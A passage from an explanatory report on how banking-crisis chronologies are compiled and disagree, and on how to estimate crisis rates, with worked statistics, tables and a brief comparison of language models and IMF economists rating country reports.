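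Liberty Street Economics reports 3,421 bank runs from 1863 to 1934, of which 1,515 ended in failure and 1,906 did not. The full paper, published the same month, reports 3,984 runs, 1,910 with failure and 2,074 without. The total number of bank failures is almost the same in both (10,330 and 10,341), so most of the additional runs with failure were probably at banks that the first count listed as failing without a run.

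The revision raises the share of runs that ended in failure from 44 to 48 percent. More than half of the banks survived in both versions, but another revision of this size could push the failure share above half.

### How accurate the newspaper database is

Correia and colleagues checked their database against two histories of American banking panics by the economist Elmus Wicker, an 1893 list in the trade journal *Bradstreet's*, and runs that eight undergraduates found during a month of searching a commercial newspaper archive.

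| Source of known events | Share found, all banks | Share found, national banks |
|---|---|---|
| Wicker's histories | 85.0% of 100 runs | 94.1% of 34 runs |
| Undergraduates' search | 86.0% of 271 runs | 94.3% of 87 runs |
| *Bradstreet's* list of banks that suspended payments | not tested | 93.5% of 123 suspensions |

In a fourth test, the database contained 18 of 19 prominent failures and near-failures from another economist's study.

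In the first two comparisons, a run counts as found if the database dates it within twelve months of the true date. With a one-month limit, the share of runs found from the undergraduates' list falls from 86 to 79 percent. The difference matters little for annual data, but more for anyone tracing how a panic spread from city to city.

These percentages are true positive rates, so they do not measure how many of the database's entries are wrong. Correia and colleagues say the language models very rarely made errors, and they have published the articles behind each episode so that others can check. Some indirect evidence also suggests that the recorded runs were real. Failed national banks with a reported run had lost, on average, 5 percentage points more of their deposits before closing than other failed banks. Runs on national banks were also about six times as common in years that Baron,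 Verner and Xiong's chronology lists as banking crises.

When the database missed a known run, it was usually because the collection had no article about the run or the bank was not on the researchers' list. They could match about 94 percent of the names that looked like those of national banks, but only 75 percent of all bank names, which helps explain the lower scores for state and private banks.

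Newspaper coverage also varies over time. Because of copyright, the main collection falls from 7.3 million articles for 1922 to 1.3 million for 1930, as the Great Depression was beginning. The researchers added articles from commercial archives for these years, but a change in the number of recorded runs could still partly reflect the change in sources. Small banks received less coverage than large ones, and during a panic newspapers sometimes reported runs across a city without naming every bank.

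The most extreme gap comes in March 1933, when President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. The database has fewer than a thousand suspensions from then until the end of 1934, probably because newspapers saw no need to list individual banks when all of them were shut.

### Language models compared with economists

Deciding whether a whole banking system was in crisis takes more judgement than deciding whether depositors ran on a particular bank, which is mostly a question of fact. Language models are less reliable at tasks that take more judgement. *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026) compared several of OpenAI's GPT models with IMF economists on 543 IMF country reports.

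The models and the economists rated each report from 1 to 4 on how well it analysed macrofinancial issues, meaning the links between a country's financial system and the rest of its economy. They also answered 40 yes-or-no questions about its contents, though the economists' answers cover only 2022 to 2024. Ganum and Atashbar counted two ratings as agreeing if both were at least 3 or both were below 3.

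For the 2024 reports, the more advanced models' answers matched the economists' on 71 to 75 percent of ratings and 76 to 81 percent of yes-or-no questions. On the 2022 and 2023 reports, agreement on ratings ranged from 44 to 74 percent. The newest model tested, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so these scores are dated. Economists can also disagree with one another, so some mismatches may not be model errors.

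The models rated the reports more generously than the economists did and gave especially few low marks. The economists gave a rating of 3 or higher to only 71 percent of the 2024 reports that the o1 model rated that highly. The ratings measure the quality of the reports, not the health of the economies, so a report on a country in deep trouble deserves a high mark if it analyses the trouble well. The models' generosity is therefore not evidence that they underestimate the risk of a crisis.

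Ganum and Atashbar suggest that the models may have given reports credit just for including a topic, or that training them to be helpful made them less critical. Giving the models examples of good and bad reports, and using more advanced models, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The models were also not fully consistent. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 again on a sample of 35 reports, it repeated 93 percent of its yes-or-no answers, and its ratings stayed on the same side of 3 83 percent of the time. The models' stated confidence was not reliable either. GPT-4.1 gave its yes-or-no answers an average confidence of 86 percent but matched the economists on only 76 percent of them.

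Some mismatches came from reading a question too literally. One question was whether a report covered financial policies outside a given list. The models often answered yes because the report mentioned deposit insurance or financial technology, but the economists generally wanted a substantial discussion. A researcher using a language model to apply Laeven and Valencia's rule could have the same problem. The rule counts only "significant" guarantees and nationalizations, and a report may mention either without showing that it was large enough.

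## Selection and coding errors and what they do to estimates

Compilers often code the same country and year differently. In Greenwood and colleagues' sample, crises begin in 4.0 percent of country-years on Baron and colleagues' list, 3.6 percent on Reinhart and Rogoff's, and 2.6 percent on Jordà, Schularick and Taylor's. A typical country would therefore have a crisis every 25 years on the first list and every 38 years on the last.

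About half of that gap exists because the lists cover different countries and years. For the 858 country-years that all three cover, the figures are 3.5, 3.0 and 2.8 percent, or roughly 30, 26 and 24 crises.

Crisis lists with similar totals can contain different crises or date them differently. Baron and colleagues date British crises to 1973, 1991 and 2008, while Jordà, Schularick and Taylor use 1974, 1991 and 2007, so the two lists agree only on 1991. Reinhart and Rogoff add British crises in 1984 and 1995. For Germany, Baron and colleagues show that Reinhart and Rogoff list seven crises and a 2012 list by Schularick and Taylor has six, but only three begin in the same year in both.

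Chaudron and de Haan (2014), in *Identifying and Dating Systemic Banking Crises*, measured how much lists of crises disagreed across 99 countries from 1976 to 2004. They compared Reinhart and Rogoff's list, Laeven and Valencia's, and an older one that Gerard Caprio and Daniela Klingebiel began at the World Bank. They counted every year of a crisis, not just the first, so the shares are much higher than the base rates above.

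| Lists compared | In crisis on the first list | In crisis on the second list | In crisis on both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caprio and Klingebiel; Reinhart and Rogoff | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.2% | 0.83 |
| Caprio and Klingebiel (systemic only); Laeven and Valencia | 15.2% | 12.3% | 8.3% | 0.54 |
| Laeven and Valencia; Reinhart and Rogoff | 12.3% | 16.3% | 8.0% | 0.49 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It is more useful than simple agreement because most years are calm. The second pair of lists agree on 89 percent of all country-years, but on only 44 percent of those that at least one list codes as a crisis. Part of the disagreement comes from Laeven and Valencia's five-year cap on the length of a crisis.

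The first pair's high score is less reassuring because Reinhart and Rogoff took many of their dates from Caprio and Klingebiel. Chaudron and de Haan also filled in dates missing from one list with dates from the others, which makes the lists look more alike.

### Checking the dates against bank failures

To find out which dates were right, Chaudron and de Haan collected monthly records of losses at failed banks for four crises on which the lists disagreed. For Japan and Norway, they used official support as a stand-in for losses. They defined a crisis as losses in one month of at least 10 percent of the banking system's equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

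| Crisis | Reinhart and Rogoff | Caprio and Klingebiel | Laeven and Valencia | When losses passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US savings and loans | 1984–1991 | 1988–1991, not systemic | 1988, borderline | Never |
| Japan | 1992–1997 | 1992, no end date | 1997–2001 | Four months between November 1998 and August 2000 |
| Norway | 1987–1993 | 1990–1993 | 1991–1993 | December 1991 to April 1992 |
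| Turkey | 2000 | 2000, no end date | 2000–2001 | January and December 1999, October 2000 to July 2001, June 2002 |

Reinhart and Rogoff's dates fit the bank failures worst. They end Japan's crisis before most of its failures and start Norway's a year before its first. They start the American crisis in 1984, when fewer institutions failed than in 1982. Chaudron and de Haan suspect that this date comes from the failure of Continental Illinois, a large commercial bank. Its losses came from loans to energy companies and developing countries, not from the mortgages that ruined the savings and loans.

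Chaudron and de Haan conclude that Laeven and Valencia's list is the most accurate, but their test favours that list. The test uses records of bank failures and support, which depend on when the authorities decide to act, and Laeven and Valencia also date crises by official action. The records show almost no failures in Japan in the early 1990s, for example, because regulators let badly damaged banks stay open.

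The monthly threshold also works poorly for slow crises. A banking system that lost 5 percent of its starting equity each month would have none left in under two years, yet it would never reach the threshold.

### Crises noticed because a recession followed

Someone who compiles a list of crises from histories already knows how each episode ended. Historians have a reason to look for bank trouble just before a deep recession, and they will often find some. They may never mention similar trouble before a good year. This error is in the crisis labels, whereas look-ahead bias arises when a forecaster tests a model.

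In *Salient Crises, Quiet Crises*, an earlier version of their study, Baron, Verner and Xiong (2019) repeat Christina and David Romer's warning that such hindsight may exaggerate the severity of the average crisis. Hindsight would also make crises look too rare. Suppose 20 episodes of bank distress occur, and half cost 8 percent of GDP and half 2 percent, for an average of 5 percent. If compilers record nine of the costly episodes but only three of the mild ones, they will have 12 crises with an average cost of 6.5 percent.

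In this example, severity is 30 percent too high and frequency is 40 percent too low. The errors only partly cancel out, leaving frequency multiplied by severity 22 percent too low, because the missing episodes also caused losses.

Hindsight can also make crises look more predictable than they were. If researchers code bank trouble as a crisis mainly when a recession follows, anything that predicts recessions will seem to predict banking crises too.

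### Forgotten crises and crises that never happened

Baron and colleagues combined six earlier chronologies and checked them against bank share prices and written records. They added 27 crises and removed 53.

Some of the 27 were new only because they were recent, such as the euro-area crises of 2011. Others had been overlooked. In Belgium in the 1870s, several banks failed after a boom, three larger ones had to reorganize, and bank shares lost 37 percent. In Japan in 1922, a lumber company that had been speculating went bankrupt, setting off bank runs that had spread across much of the country by December. Japan also had banking crises in 1920 and 1923, which may be why earlier compilers missed the one in between.

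The 27 missed crises had larger average falls in GDP than Baron and colleagues' list as a whole. If compilers had noticed crises mainly because of the recessions that followed, the ones they missed should have been mild. But this is only weak evidence against hindsight bias, because Baron and colleagues' strict criteria made mild episodes unlikely to be among the 27, and the euro-area crises among them were already well known.

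Even without a panic, GDP was 2.9 percent lower three years after bank shares crashed. When Baron and colleagues excluded all years within three years of a panic or widespread bank failures, falls in bank shares were still followed by GDP losses nearly as large as in the full sample.

A list of crises that omits quiet distress makes damaging episodes look rarer than they are. It also counts the omitted episodes as calm years, which makes calm years look worse than they are and the additional harm from a crisis look smaller.

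Quiet distress can also make a warning model look worse than it is, because an alarm that came before an unrecorded crisis counts as a false alarm. Greenwood and colleagues' results suggest this is not a large problem for their model. In the three years after false alarms, GDP grew by 1.3 percentage points more than usual if the alarm was based on business debt and 0.9 points less if it was based on household debt, but neither difference was statistically significant. If many of these alarms had preceded hidden crises, growth should have been clearly weaker. But Greenwood and colleagues used Baron and colleagues' list, which already includes many quiet crises, so the result might not hold for a list based on panics.

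Some of the 53 removed episodes were probably mistakes. Reinhart and Rogoff list a German banking crisis in 1977, explaining only that "Giro institutions faced problems". Baron and colleagues found no sign of unusual bank trouble in newspapers from the time, and German bank shares had fallen by only 12 percent.

Italy's supposed crisis of 1935 appears in three sources, but all three rely on one judgement, made in a 1991 study by Ben Bernanke and Harold James. Michael Bordo and others took the crisis from that study for their 2001 list, and Reinhart and Rogoff took it from them. Italy's main banking crisis had broken out in 1930 and was largely over by 1935. The only bank recorded as failing in 1935 was one that the state had nationalized years earlier and was finally winding up.

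Other mistakes come from loose language. Older writers used "panic" and "financial crisis" for currency collapses, government defaults and stock market crashes as well as bank trouble, and later compilers sometimes counted all of these as banking crises.

Spurious crises make crises look more frequent and less severe on average, the opposite of hindsight's effect. Baron and colleagues removed 44 episodes from Reinhart and Rogoff's list. GDP fell by an average of 2.1 percent in those episodes, compared with 5.5 percent in the crises on Baron and colleagues' own list. Spurious crises also lower the true positive rate of a model that predicts crises from credit booms, because there is no reason to expect a boom before a crisis that never happened.

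### Onset dates that come too late

Banks usually start losing money well before anyone closes or rescues them. Baron and colleagues found that bank shares had fallen by 30 percent an average of about three months before the onset dates in earlier lists. This is a cautious estimate, because they assumed that each crisis on those lists began in January. They also report that Boyd, De Nicolò and Rodionova (2019), in *Banking Crises and Crisis Dating*, found that bank lending was already shrinking before the recorded onset.

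Dating a crisis too late can make its effects look like predictors. Suppose a boom ends in year 2, banks start losing money in year 3 and cut their lending in year 4, and the government intervenes in year 5. If a chronology puts the onset in year 5, a model with a two-year horizon treats years 3 and 4 as the pre-crisis period. It will then treat shrinking credit and slow growth as predictors of crises, and the boom in years 1 and 2 as harmless. The model may do well in tests that use the same late dates, but its alarms will come too late to prevent the crisis.

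Whether Greenwood and colleagues' model predicted Japan's crisis depends on the start date used. The model gave warnings for both business and household debt in 1988 and 1989. Baron and colleagues say that bank distress began in 1990, which would make both years' warnings correct at a three-year horizon. Laeven and Valencia date the crisis to 1997, which would make the warnings false alarms and mean that the model missed the crisis.

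The date assigned to a crisis can also change what seems to have caused it. Norway's GDP fell by 0.2 percent in 1988, its worst year of the period. This downturn looks like a result of the banking crisis if the crisis began in 1987, as Reinhart and Rogoff date it, but like a cause if it began in 1991, as Laeven and Valencia do. Estimates of severity also depend on the date, because a researcher who measures losses from a late onset may leave out output that the country had already lost.

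### One long crisis or several

Jordà, Schularick and Taylor treat Europe's banking troubles of 2008 and 2010–2011 as one crisis, while Baron and colleagues count two. Splitting a long crisis raises the base rate and divides the losses between two episodes. It also means measuring the second loss against an already depressed economy.

Counting a relapse as a separate crisis can also make a warning model look worse. The looser of Greenwood and colleagues' two warning criteria, which requires only moderately fast growth in debt and asset prices, missed nine of 50 crises. Seven of those nine came soon after an earlier crisis, including those in Japan in 1997 and 2001 and in Portugal in 2011 and 2014. A country still recovering from one crisis is unlikely to have a credit boom before the next. If a compiler merged those seven with the crises before them, the model's true positive rate would rise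 from 82 to 95 percent. Greenwood and colleagues suggest looking for separate indicators of a relapse.

The lists also disagree about when crises ended. Reinhart and Rogoff have Mexico's 1981 crisis lasting until 1992, but Laeven and Valencia end it in 1985 because they cap crises at five years. If Mexican banks were still in trouble after 1985, Laeven and Valencia's dates count years of weak lending as calm. Fast debt growth then looks more unusual in calm years than it really is, and so more useful as a warning.

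### Thin records

For many poorer countries, the original records are too vague for annual data. Caprio and Klingebiel date one crisis in Chad only to the "1980s" and banking trouble in São Tomé and Príncipe to the "1980s and 1990s". Reinhart and Rogoff date Chad's crisis from 1980 to 1989, while Laeven and Valencia date it to 1983 alone. In a spreadsheet, these years look as precise as well-documented ones.

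The three lists also differ on how many years the Central African Republic spent in crisis.

| List | Crisis years in the Central African Republic |
|---|---|
| Reinhart and Rogoff | 1976–1982 and 1988–1999 |
| Caprio and Klingebiel | 1976–1992 and 1995–1999 |
| Laeven and Valencia | 1976 and 1995–1996 |

The two longer versions cover 19 and 22 years, and the shortest covers only three. A researcher can't easily tell which is right. As Baron and colleagues complained in 2019, Reinhart and Rogoff and Caprio and Klingebiel wrote only a few sentences about each crisis. Schularick and Taylor surveyed experts on each country but did not publish their documentation. Baron and colleagues name Laeven and Valencia as the exception.

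Where records are thin, the recorded crises are probably the largest ones. Estimates for poor countries are therefore likely to understate how often crises happen and overstate how severe they usually are.

Thin records can also distort trends. On Baron and colleagues' list, nearly all nineteenth-century crises involved panics, while crises without panics became more common after the Second World War. They suggest that governments became better at stopping panics, through deposit insurance, central bank lending and tolerance of weak banks. This explanation is plausible, but better records could produce the same trend, because a bank that quietly lost most of its capital in 1880 left less evidence than one that suffered a run. Old share prices help reveal such losses, but Baron and colleagues still needed written evidence of widespread bank failures to count an episode without a panic as a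 crisis.

### Crises that governments averted

Some errors would remain even with perfect records, because government policy affects what there is to record. Chaudron and de Haan cite three objections that Jürgen von Hagen and Tai-Kuang Ho raised to dating crises by official intervention. Governments may intervene to help only a few banks, they tend to act only after a crisis has done serious damage, and central banks sometimes solve the problem without any such intervention.

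The way a country responds to bank failures can delay the recorded start of a crisis, as it did in Norway. Thirteen small and medium-sized Norwegian banks failed between 1988 and 1990. Other banks took them over, with money from the industry's guarantee funds and loans from the central bank. Laeven and Valencia date the crisis from October 1991, when the state announced its support measures. If the earlier takeovers had been enough, their list might not have included a Norwegian crisis.

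A chronology dated in this way mostly records trouble that early action failed to stop. It therefore understates how often banking systems get into danger and overstates the average cost when they do, because it omits the least costly cases, which were resolved early.

A correct warning can also be counted as a false alarm if it leads governments to prevent the crisis. The hypothetical model described earlier gave 120 alarms, of which 24 were followed by a crisis, and missed 16 other crises, so its precision was 20 percent and its true positive rate was 60 percent. If governments had acted on every alarm and prevented half of the 24 crises, those 12 alarms would have been counted as false, and precision would have fallen to 10 percent. Only 12 of the 28 remaining crises would have followed an alarm, so the true positive rate would have fallen to 43 percent. If governments had prevented all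 24, both figures would have been zero, even though the model's warnings were just as good.

The damage is worse if someone then trains a new model on these data. The model would classify the old warning signs as harmless, and a government that trusted it might stop acting on them.

This problem is probably small in Greenwood and colleagues' data, because their forecasts end in 2012 and regulators adopted many of the tools for restraining credit booms only after the 2008 crisis. It is likely to matter more in later data. Greenwood and colleagues found normal growth after false alarms, but growth might also be normal after a government had averted a crisis. To tell false alarms from averted crises, researchers would need to know what each government did after an alarm and compare the outcomes with those of similar booms in which governments did nothing.

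### How compilers respond

Researchers can reduce selection and coding errors by combining several kinds of evidence. Baron and colleagues combine bank share prices with written records, which reduces both omissions and spurious episodes. Neither source would be enough alone, since only 57 percent of the crises on earlier lists came within a year of a 30 percent fall in bank shares. Laeven and Valencia's separate test for very large losses also reduces omissions. But combining evidence does not help identify a crisis that a government stopped before banks failed or their shares crashed.

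Borderline categories, such as Laeven and Valencia's, let researchers run their estimates with and without the doubtful cases to see how much a result depends on the cut-off. They also keep some partly averted crises in the data. This works only if the compiler lists near misses consistently, and Switzerland in 2023 is missing even from the borderline cases.

Continuous measures of distress avoid a cut-off. In their 2019 version, Baron and colleagues suggest that there may be no sharp line between an ordinary recession and a banking crisis. Continuous measures also avoid having to decide whether a long crisis is one or two. Those based on share prices or on reports written at the time, like the Romers' scale, are less affected by hindsight. However, the OECD economists whose reports the Romers used could miss quiet distress, and Baron and colleagues give Spain's 1977 crisis as an example.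 Share prices may fall less if investors expect a rescue, so policy could still affect a measure based on them.

Researchers can also repeat their analysis with several lists of crises. Greenwood and colleagues' main finding is that crises are much more likely after debt and asset prices have both grown fast. Their results were broadly similar when they replaced Baron and colleagues' crisis dates with those of Reinhart and Rogoff, and then with those of Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, so the finding doesn't depend on one team's coding.

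In *Outliers Do Matter*, Širaňová and Zeleňák (2021) used several lists of past crises to test warning indicators that the European Commission uses to monitor member states' economies. The lists agreed fairly well if onset dates could differ by a year, and indicators that predicted poorly with one list usually did so with the others. But a few crises that appeared on only some lists often determined which of the remaining indicators looked statistically significant. This was a bigger problem for banking crises than for government debt crises.

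Using several crisis lists can reveal errors that differ between them, but not mistakes that compilers copied from one another or crises that are missing from every list because a government prevented them.

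## Estimating how often crises occur

The base rate is the simplest estimate of how often crises begin. With *k* onsets in *n* country-years, the estimated annual probability in the sample that Greenwood and colleagues used is

*p* = *k* / *n* = 51 / 1,281 = 4.0 percent.

On average that is one crisis per country every 1/*p*, or 25, years, but crises don't keep to a schedule. If the risk is the same every year, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one onset in *h* years is

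1 − (1 − *p*)^*h*.

This gives 11.5 percent over three years and 64 percent over 25 years, so more than a third of countries would have no crisis in a typical 25-year period. In the real sample, a crisis began within three years of 12.0 percent of country-years, almost exactly three times the annual rate, because the same country rarely had two onsets so close together.

The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval is

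*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which here gives 2.9 to 5.1 percent, or one crisis per country every 20 to 34 years.

The estimated crisis rate depends on which country-years are counted as well as which events count as crises. Jamilov and colleagues report that bank runs began in 2.4 percent of country-years between 1800 and 2024. They start each country's record at its first run or banking crisis, or when its deposit or credit data begin, whichever is earlier. Starting a record at a crisis leaves out the calm years before it, which raises the rate. When they counted every year with any macroeconomic data, the rate fell to 1.6 percent.

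### Why the simple interval is too narrow

The formula for the interval assumes that country-years are independent. But countries borrow from the same lenders, sell to the same customers and hold one another's debts, so their crises often happen at the same time.

Bordo and Landon-Lane (2010), in *The Global Financial Crisis of 2007-08*, looked for worldwide waves of banking crises in 57 countries between 1880 and 2009. They added up the crises in neighbouring years, weighting each country by the size of its economy relative to that of the United States. They found five global crises, defined as peaks in this total that were more than three standard deviations above the average and included countries from different regions.

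| Wave | Countries with a banking crisis |
|---|---|
| 1890–1891 | 11 |
| 1907–1908 | 9 |
| 1913–1914 | 13 |
| 1931–1932 | 18 |
| 2007–2008 | 15 |

If each of the 57 countries had an independent 4 percent chance of a crisis starting each year, the probability of 15 or more starting in a given two-year period would be about one in 40,000. The 15 crises that started in 2007 and 2008 are therefore much closer to a single observation of a worldwide crisis than to 15 separate observations of national ones.

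An imaginary sample of 40 countries over 30 years shows how much this matters.

| Type of year | Number of years | Onsets in each year | Total onsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Quiet | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The 48 onsets in 1,200 country-years again give a rate of 4.0 percent and a simple interval of 2.9 to 5.1 percent. Clustering the errors by year treats each year, with all its countries, as a single observation. The forecaster calculates the share of countries entering a crisis in each year (30 percent, 2.5 percent or zero), takes the standard deviation of those 30 shares and divides it by the square root of 30. This raises the standard error from 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points and widens the interval to between 0.8 and 7.2 percent. The 1,200 country-years contain about as much information on the crisis rate as 146 independent ones would.

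Resampling, also called bootstrapping, gives a similar answer without the formula. A computer draws 30 years at random from the original 30, putting each year back after drawing it, so some years appear several times and others not at all. It keeps all 40 countries together within each year, calculates the crisis rate for the new sample, and repeats this thousands of times. In this example, the middle 95 percent of the resampled rates run from about 1.2 to 7.5 percent. About one sample in 24 contains no wave years, and the average crisis rate in those samples is only 1.1 percent. A forecaster with data from a period like that would underestimate the crisis rate by a factor of nearly four.

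Drawing single years still treats 2007 and 2008 as unrelated. A researcher can avoid this by drawing blocks of consecutive years or by treating each wave as one unit.

Greenwood and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested whether crises tend to follow booms in business debt and share prices. When they treated all country-years as independent, their t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 5.6. Clustering by year reduced it to 4.2. When they also allowed for links between different countries in different years, such as Sweden in 2005 and Denmark in 2006, it fell to 3.1. The result remained statistically significant, but the standard error had grown by 80 percent. They also resampled blocks of years and reached similar conclusions.

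These corrections work less well when a sample contains only a few waves. Five waves in 130 years is an average of one every 26 years, but if waves arrive independently, the 95 percent interval runs from one every 11 years to one every 80. No statistical method can narrow that range much without more history. Bordo and Landon-Lane's weighting also misses waves among smaller economies, because the countries in a wave must have a combined output more than 1.75 times that of the United States. This excludes the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998, which would matter a great deal in forecasts for Asia.

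Clustering matters most to institutions exposed to many countries at once, such as international lenders and the IMF. In the imaginary sample, an average of 1.6 countries enter a crisis each year, but in one year out of ten, 12 do. That would be practically impossible if the crises were independent. An emergency fund large enough for the average year would run out when 12 countries needed it at once.

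### Which countries and years to count

Before calculating a rate, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that seem similar enough to the one being forecast. This choice can change the estimated rate by far more than the width of the simple interval.

For *Is the crisis problem growing more severe?* (2001), Bordo, Eichengreen and colleagues built a database covering 120 years to find out whether crises were becoming more frequent. *Crises Now and Then* (Eichengreen and Bordo, 2002) draws on that work to compare four periods. The banking column below combines banking crises that occurred alone with "twin" crises, in which the currency also collapsed.

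| Period | Banking crises, % of country-years | Currency crises alone, % of country-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1880–1913 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 1919–1939 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| 1945–1971 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| 1973–1997, same 21 countries | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 1973–1997, 56 countries | 4.7 | 7.5 |

In the 21 countries, the rate of crises of all kinds roughly doubled, from 4.9 percent in the first period to 9.7 percent in the last. Nearly all of the increase came from currency crises. The rate of banking crises rose by only 0.8 percentage points, with a simple standard error of about 1.2 points even before allowing for crises coming in waves. These figures are therefore weak evidence that banking crises had become more common than under the gold standard.

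The years from 1945 to 1971 are the hardest to decide whether to include. Eichengreen and Bordo found only one banking crisis in that period, a twin crisis in an emerging market, and Jamilov and colleagues found almost no bank runs from the 1940s to the 1970s. Judging from Eichengreen and Bordo's counts, the banking crisis rate for the 21 countries across all four periods is about 3.9 percent. Excluding 1945 to 1971 raises it by a third, to 5.2 percent.

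A forecaster could leave those decades out because banks then worked under different rules, but shouldn't do so just because they were quiet, since dropping calm years will always raise the estimate. Governments restricted the movement of money across borders and regulated banks tightly, and Bordo and Landon-Lane connect the return of international crises after the early 1970s with the end of those controls. For a country with open capital markets today, the years since 1973 are probably a better guide. A forecaster who expects governments to bring the controls back should give the quiet decades more weight. Greenwood and colleagues' sample starts in 1950, so their 4.0 percent covers both periods and may be a little low for current conditions.

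The arrival of American federal deposit insurance in 1933 is another natural dividing line. In country-years with deposit data, Jamilov and colleagues found that the annual probability of a run was 5.6 percent before 1933 and 1.7 percent afterwards. The share of runs accompanied by a fall in total deposits also dropped, from 79 to 37 percent. (Higher inflation, which their main test ignores, may explain part of that drop.)

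After 1933, runs began in 3.4 percent of country-years with deposit insurance and 1.1 percent of those without. Insurance probably didn't cause the difference. Countries with more bank lending relative to GDP had more runs, and they may also be more likely to insure deposits. Some countries adopt insurance because their banks have been in trouble, and runs are easier to find in countries with a large press. Jamilov and colleagues found that the chance of a systemic run was about 1.5 percentage points lower after countries introduced insurance, though they don't claim that this proves cause and effect. A forecaster who moves a country from the 1.1 percent group to the 3.4 percent group when it insures its deposits would raise the estimated risk after a reform that more likely reduced the actual risk.

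Whether to estimate crisis rates separately for rich and poor countries depends on the type of crisis. In Eichengreen and Bordo's figures for 1973 to 1997, adding 35 countries, most of them emerging markets, to the original 21 hardly changed the rate of banking crises but raised that of currency crises by almost half. Jamilov and colleagues found that bank runs were more common in advanced economies than in emerging ones before 1933, at 7.3 percent against 5.1 percent, but that the gap shrank to half a percentage point after that. Better records in rich countries could explain some of the early gap.

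*Financial Crises Credit Booms and External Imbalances* argues against simply combining advanced and emerging economies, because emerging ones have had problems, such as weak institutions and hyperinflation, that advanced ones have mostly avoided. The study follows 14 advanced economies over 140 years. This keeps the countries similar but assumes that France in 1880 is a better guide to France today than present-day Indonesia is. That isn't obvious for banking, because in 1880 France had no deposit insurance and its currency was tied to metal.

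### What a quiet period can show

Recent years have been unusually calm. Laeven and Valencia list only two episodes that began between 2020 and 2025, in Vietnam and Sri Lanka, and class both as borderline. The 2018 edition of their database lists 151 crises in 7,488 country-years, a rate of 2.0 percent. At that rate, its 156 countries should have had about 19 new crises in six years.

A result this low would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance if crises were independent, and the forecaster would have to conclude that the risk had fallen. It is much less surprising if crises come in waves, because most years between waves are quiet. Laeven and Valencia credit the calm to stronger bank regulation since 2008 and to the huge support governments gave during the COVID-19 pandemic. They may well be right, since the pandemic was a severe test. But they also note that crises were rare in the mid-2000s.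 A forecaster who lowered the estimated risk in 2006 because of that calm would have done so just before the wave of 2007 and 2008.

### Countries with no recorded crisis

For a country that has never had a crisis, *k*/*n* gives a probability of zero, which is not credible. A country with an annual risk of 5.2 percent, which is above the average rate in any of the main chronologies, would still have had a 5 percent chance of no crisis in the 56 years from 1970 to 2025. Even if every country faced the same 2 percent annual risk, about a third would have gone 56 years without a crisis by luck alone.

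When a country has had many crises, its past rate is likely to overstate its future risk, because some of those crises were probably bad luck. Argentina has had four since 1970, the most of any country on Laeven and Valencia's list, which gives it a rate of 7.1 percent a year.

One solution is to give every country the group's average rate, called complete pooling, but this throws away whatever a country's own history can add. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each country's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the country has a shorter record. A simple version is

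(*k* + *m* × *p*₀) / (*n* + *m*),

where *p*₀ is the group average and *m* is the weight given to it, measured in country-years. The formula acts as if each country had, on top of its own record, another *m* years in which crises came at the average rate. With an average of 2 percent and *m* set to 100, the estimates are as follows.

| Country's record | Its own rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
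| No crises in 56 years | 0% | 1.3% |
| No crises in 15 years | 0% | 1.7% |
| One crisis in 56 years | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Four crises in 56 years (Argentina) | 7.1% | 3.8% |

The 15-year record ends up closer to the average than the 56-year one because it contains less evidence that the country is safe.

The right value of *m* depends on how much countries' true crisis rates differ. If their records vary far more than chance would explain, *m* should be small, so that each country's own history counts for more. Laeven and Valencia's list suggests a larger *m*. Only five countries have three or more crises, while scattering 164 crises at random over 156 countries would produce about 14 such countries. This check is crude because a long crisis counts only once and a country that has just repaired its banks may be safe for a while, so repeat crises could be rare even in countries that are prone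 to them. Still, the list gives little reason to make a very low estimate for a country just because it has no recorded crises, or a very high one for Argentina.

Partial pooling also depends on the reference class. It would pull the estimates for both Switzerland and Chad towards the same average, which makes sense only if the forecaster had no prior reason to expect their risks to differ. If there was such a reason, the forecaster can pool countries within groups, such as income groups, and then pull the group averages towards one another in the same way. Neither approach corrects for unrecorded crises.

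### Rare disasters and longer histories

The rarer an event is, the more years of data are needed to estimate how often it occurs. If a severe depression has a one-in-200 chance of starting each year, about three countries in four will have none in 60 years. Data that begin after the Second World War could easily make such an event look almost impossible in rich countries.

For *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008), Robert Barro and José Ursúa assembled long annual series of consumption and GDP per person for several dozen countries. They defined a disaster as a fall of at least 10 percent from peak to trough, however long it took, and included falls caused by wars as well as banking collapses. They divided the number of disasters by the number of years in which a country was not already in one, because a new disaster could begin only in those years. This gave a chance of about 3.5 percent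 a year that a disaster would begin. The average fall was a little over 20 percent.

That rate is close to the one for banking crises, but the events are different. Many banking crises never reduce GDP by 10 percent, and war caused many of the worst disasters on Barro and Ursúa's list. Their figure is therefore unsuitable for estimating the risk of financial crises alone, but it suits a pension fund or a government that wants to know how often incomes collapse for any reason.

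The longer history mainly adds the period from 1914 to 1945. Most of the largest falls came in the two world wars and the Great Depression, so the problem of waves is extreme here too. A sample with more than a hundred national disasters contains only about three worldwide ones. Three events in 137 years are consistent with an average rate anywhere from one every 16 years to one every 220.

Barro and Ursúa's basic calculation also pools all countries and years, so it assumes the risk was the same in 1900 as it is now. There are good reasons to doubt this. Central banks have learned to lend in a panic, and most governments now insure deposits and spend more in recessions. But modern weapons could make another world war far more destructive than the last. Leaving out the wars doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining worldwide disasters come largely from a single episode, the Great Depression.

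The choice of countries may also bias the estimate. Bordo and Landon-Lane point out that countries with long statistical records are not a random sample, because the availability of data probably depends on how developed a country is. Countries with figures going back to 1870 are disproportionately those that grew rich, and statistics are most likely to be missing for years when a state was collapsing. Both gaps would tend to make disasters look rarer than they were.

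## Estimating lost output and public cost

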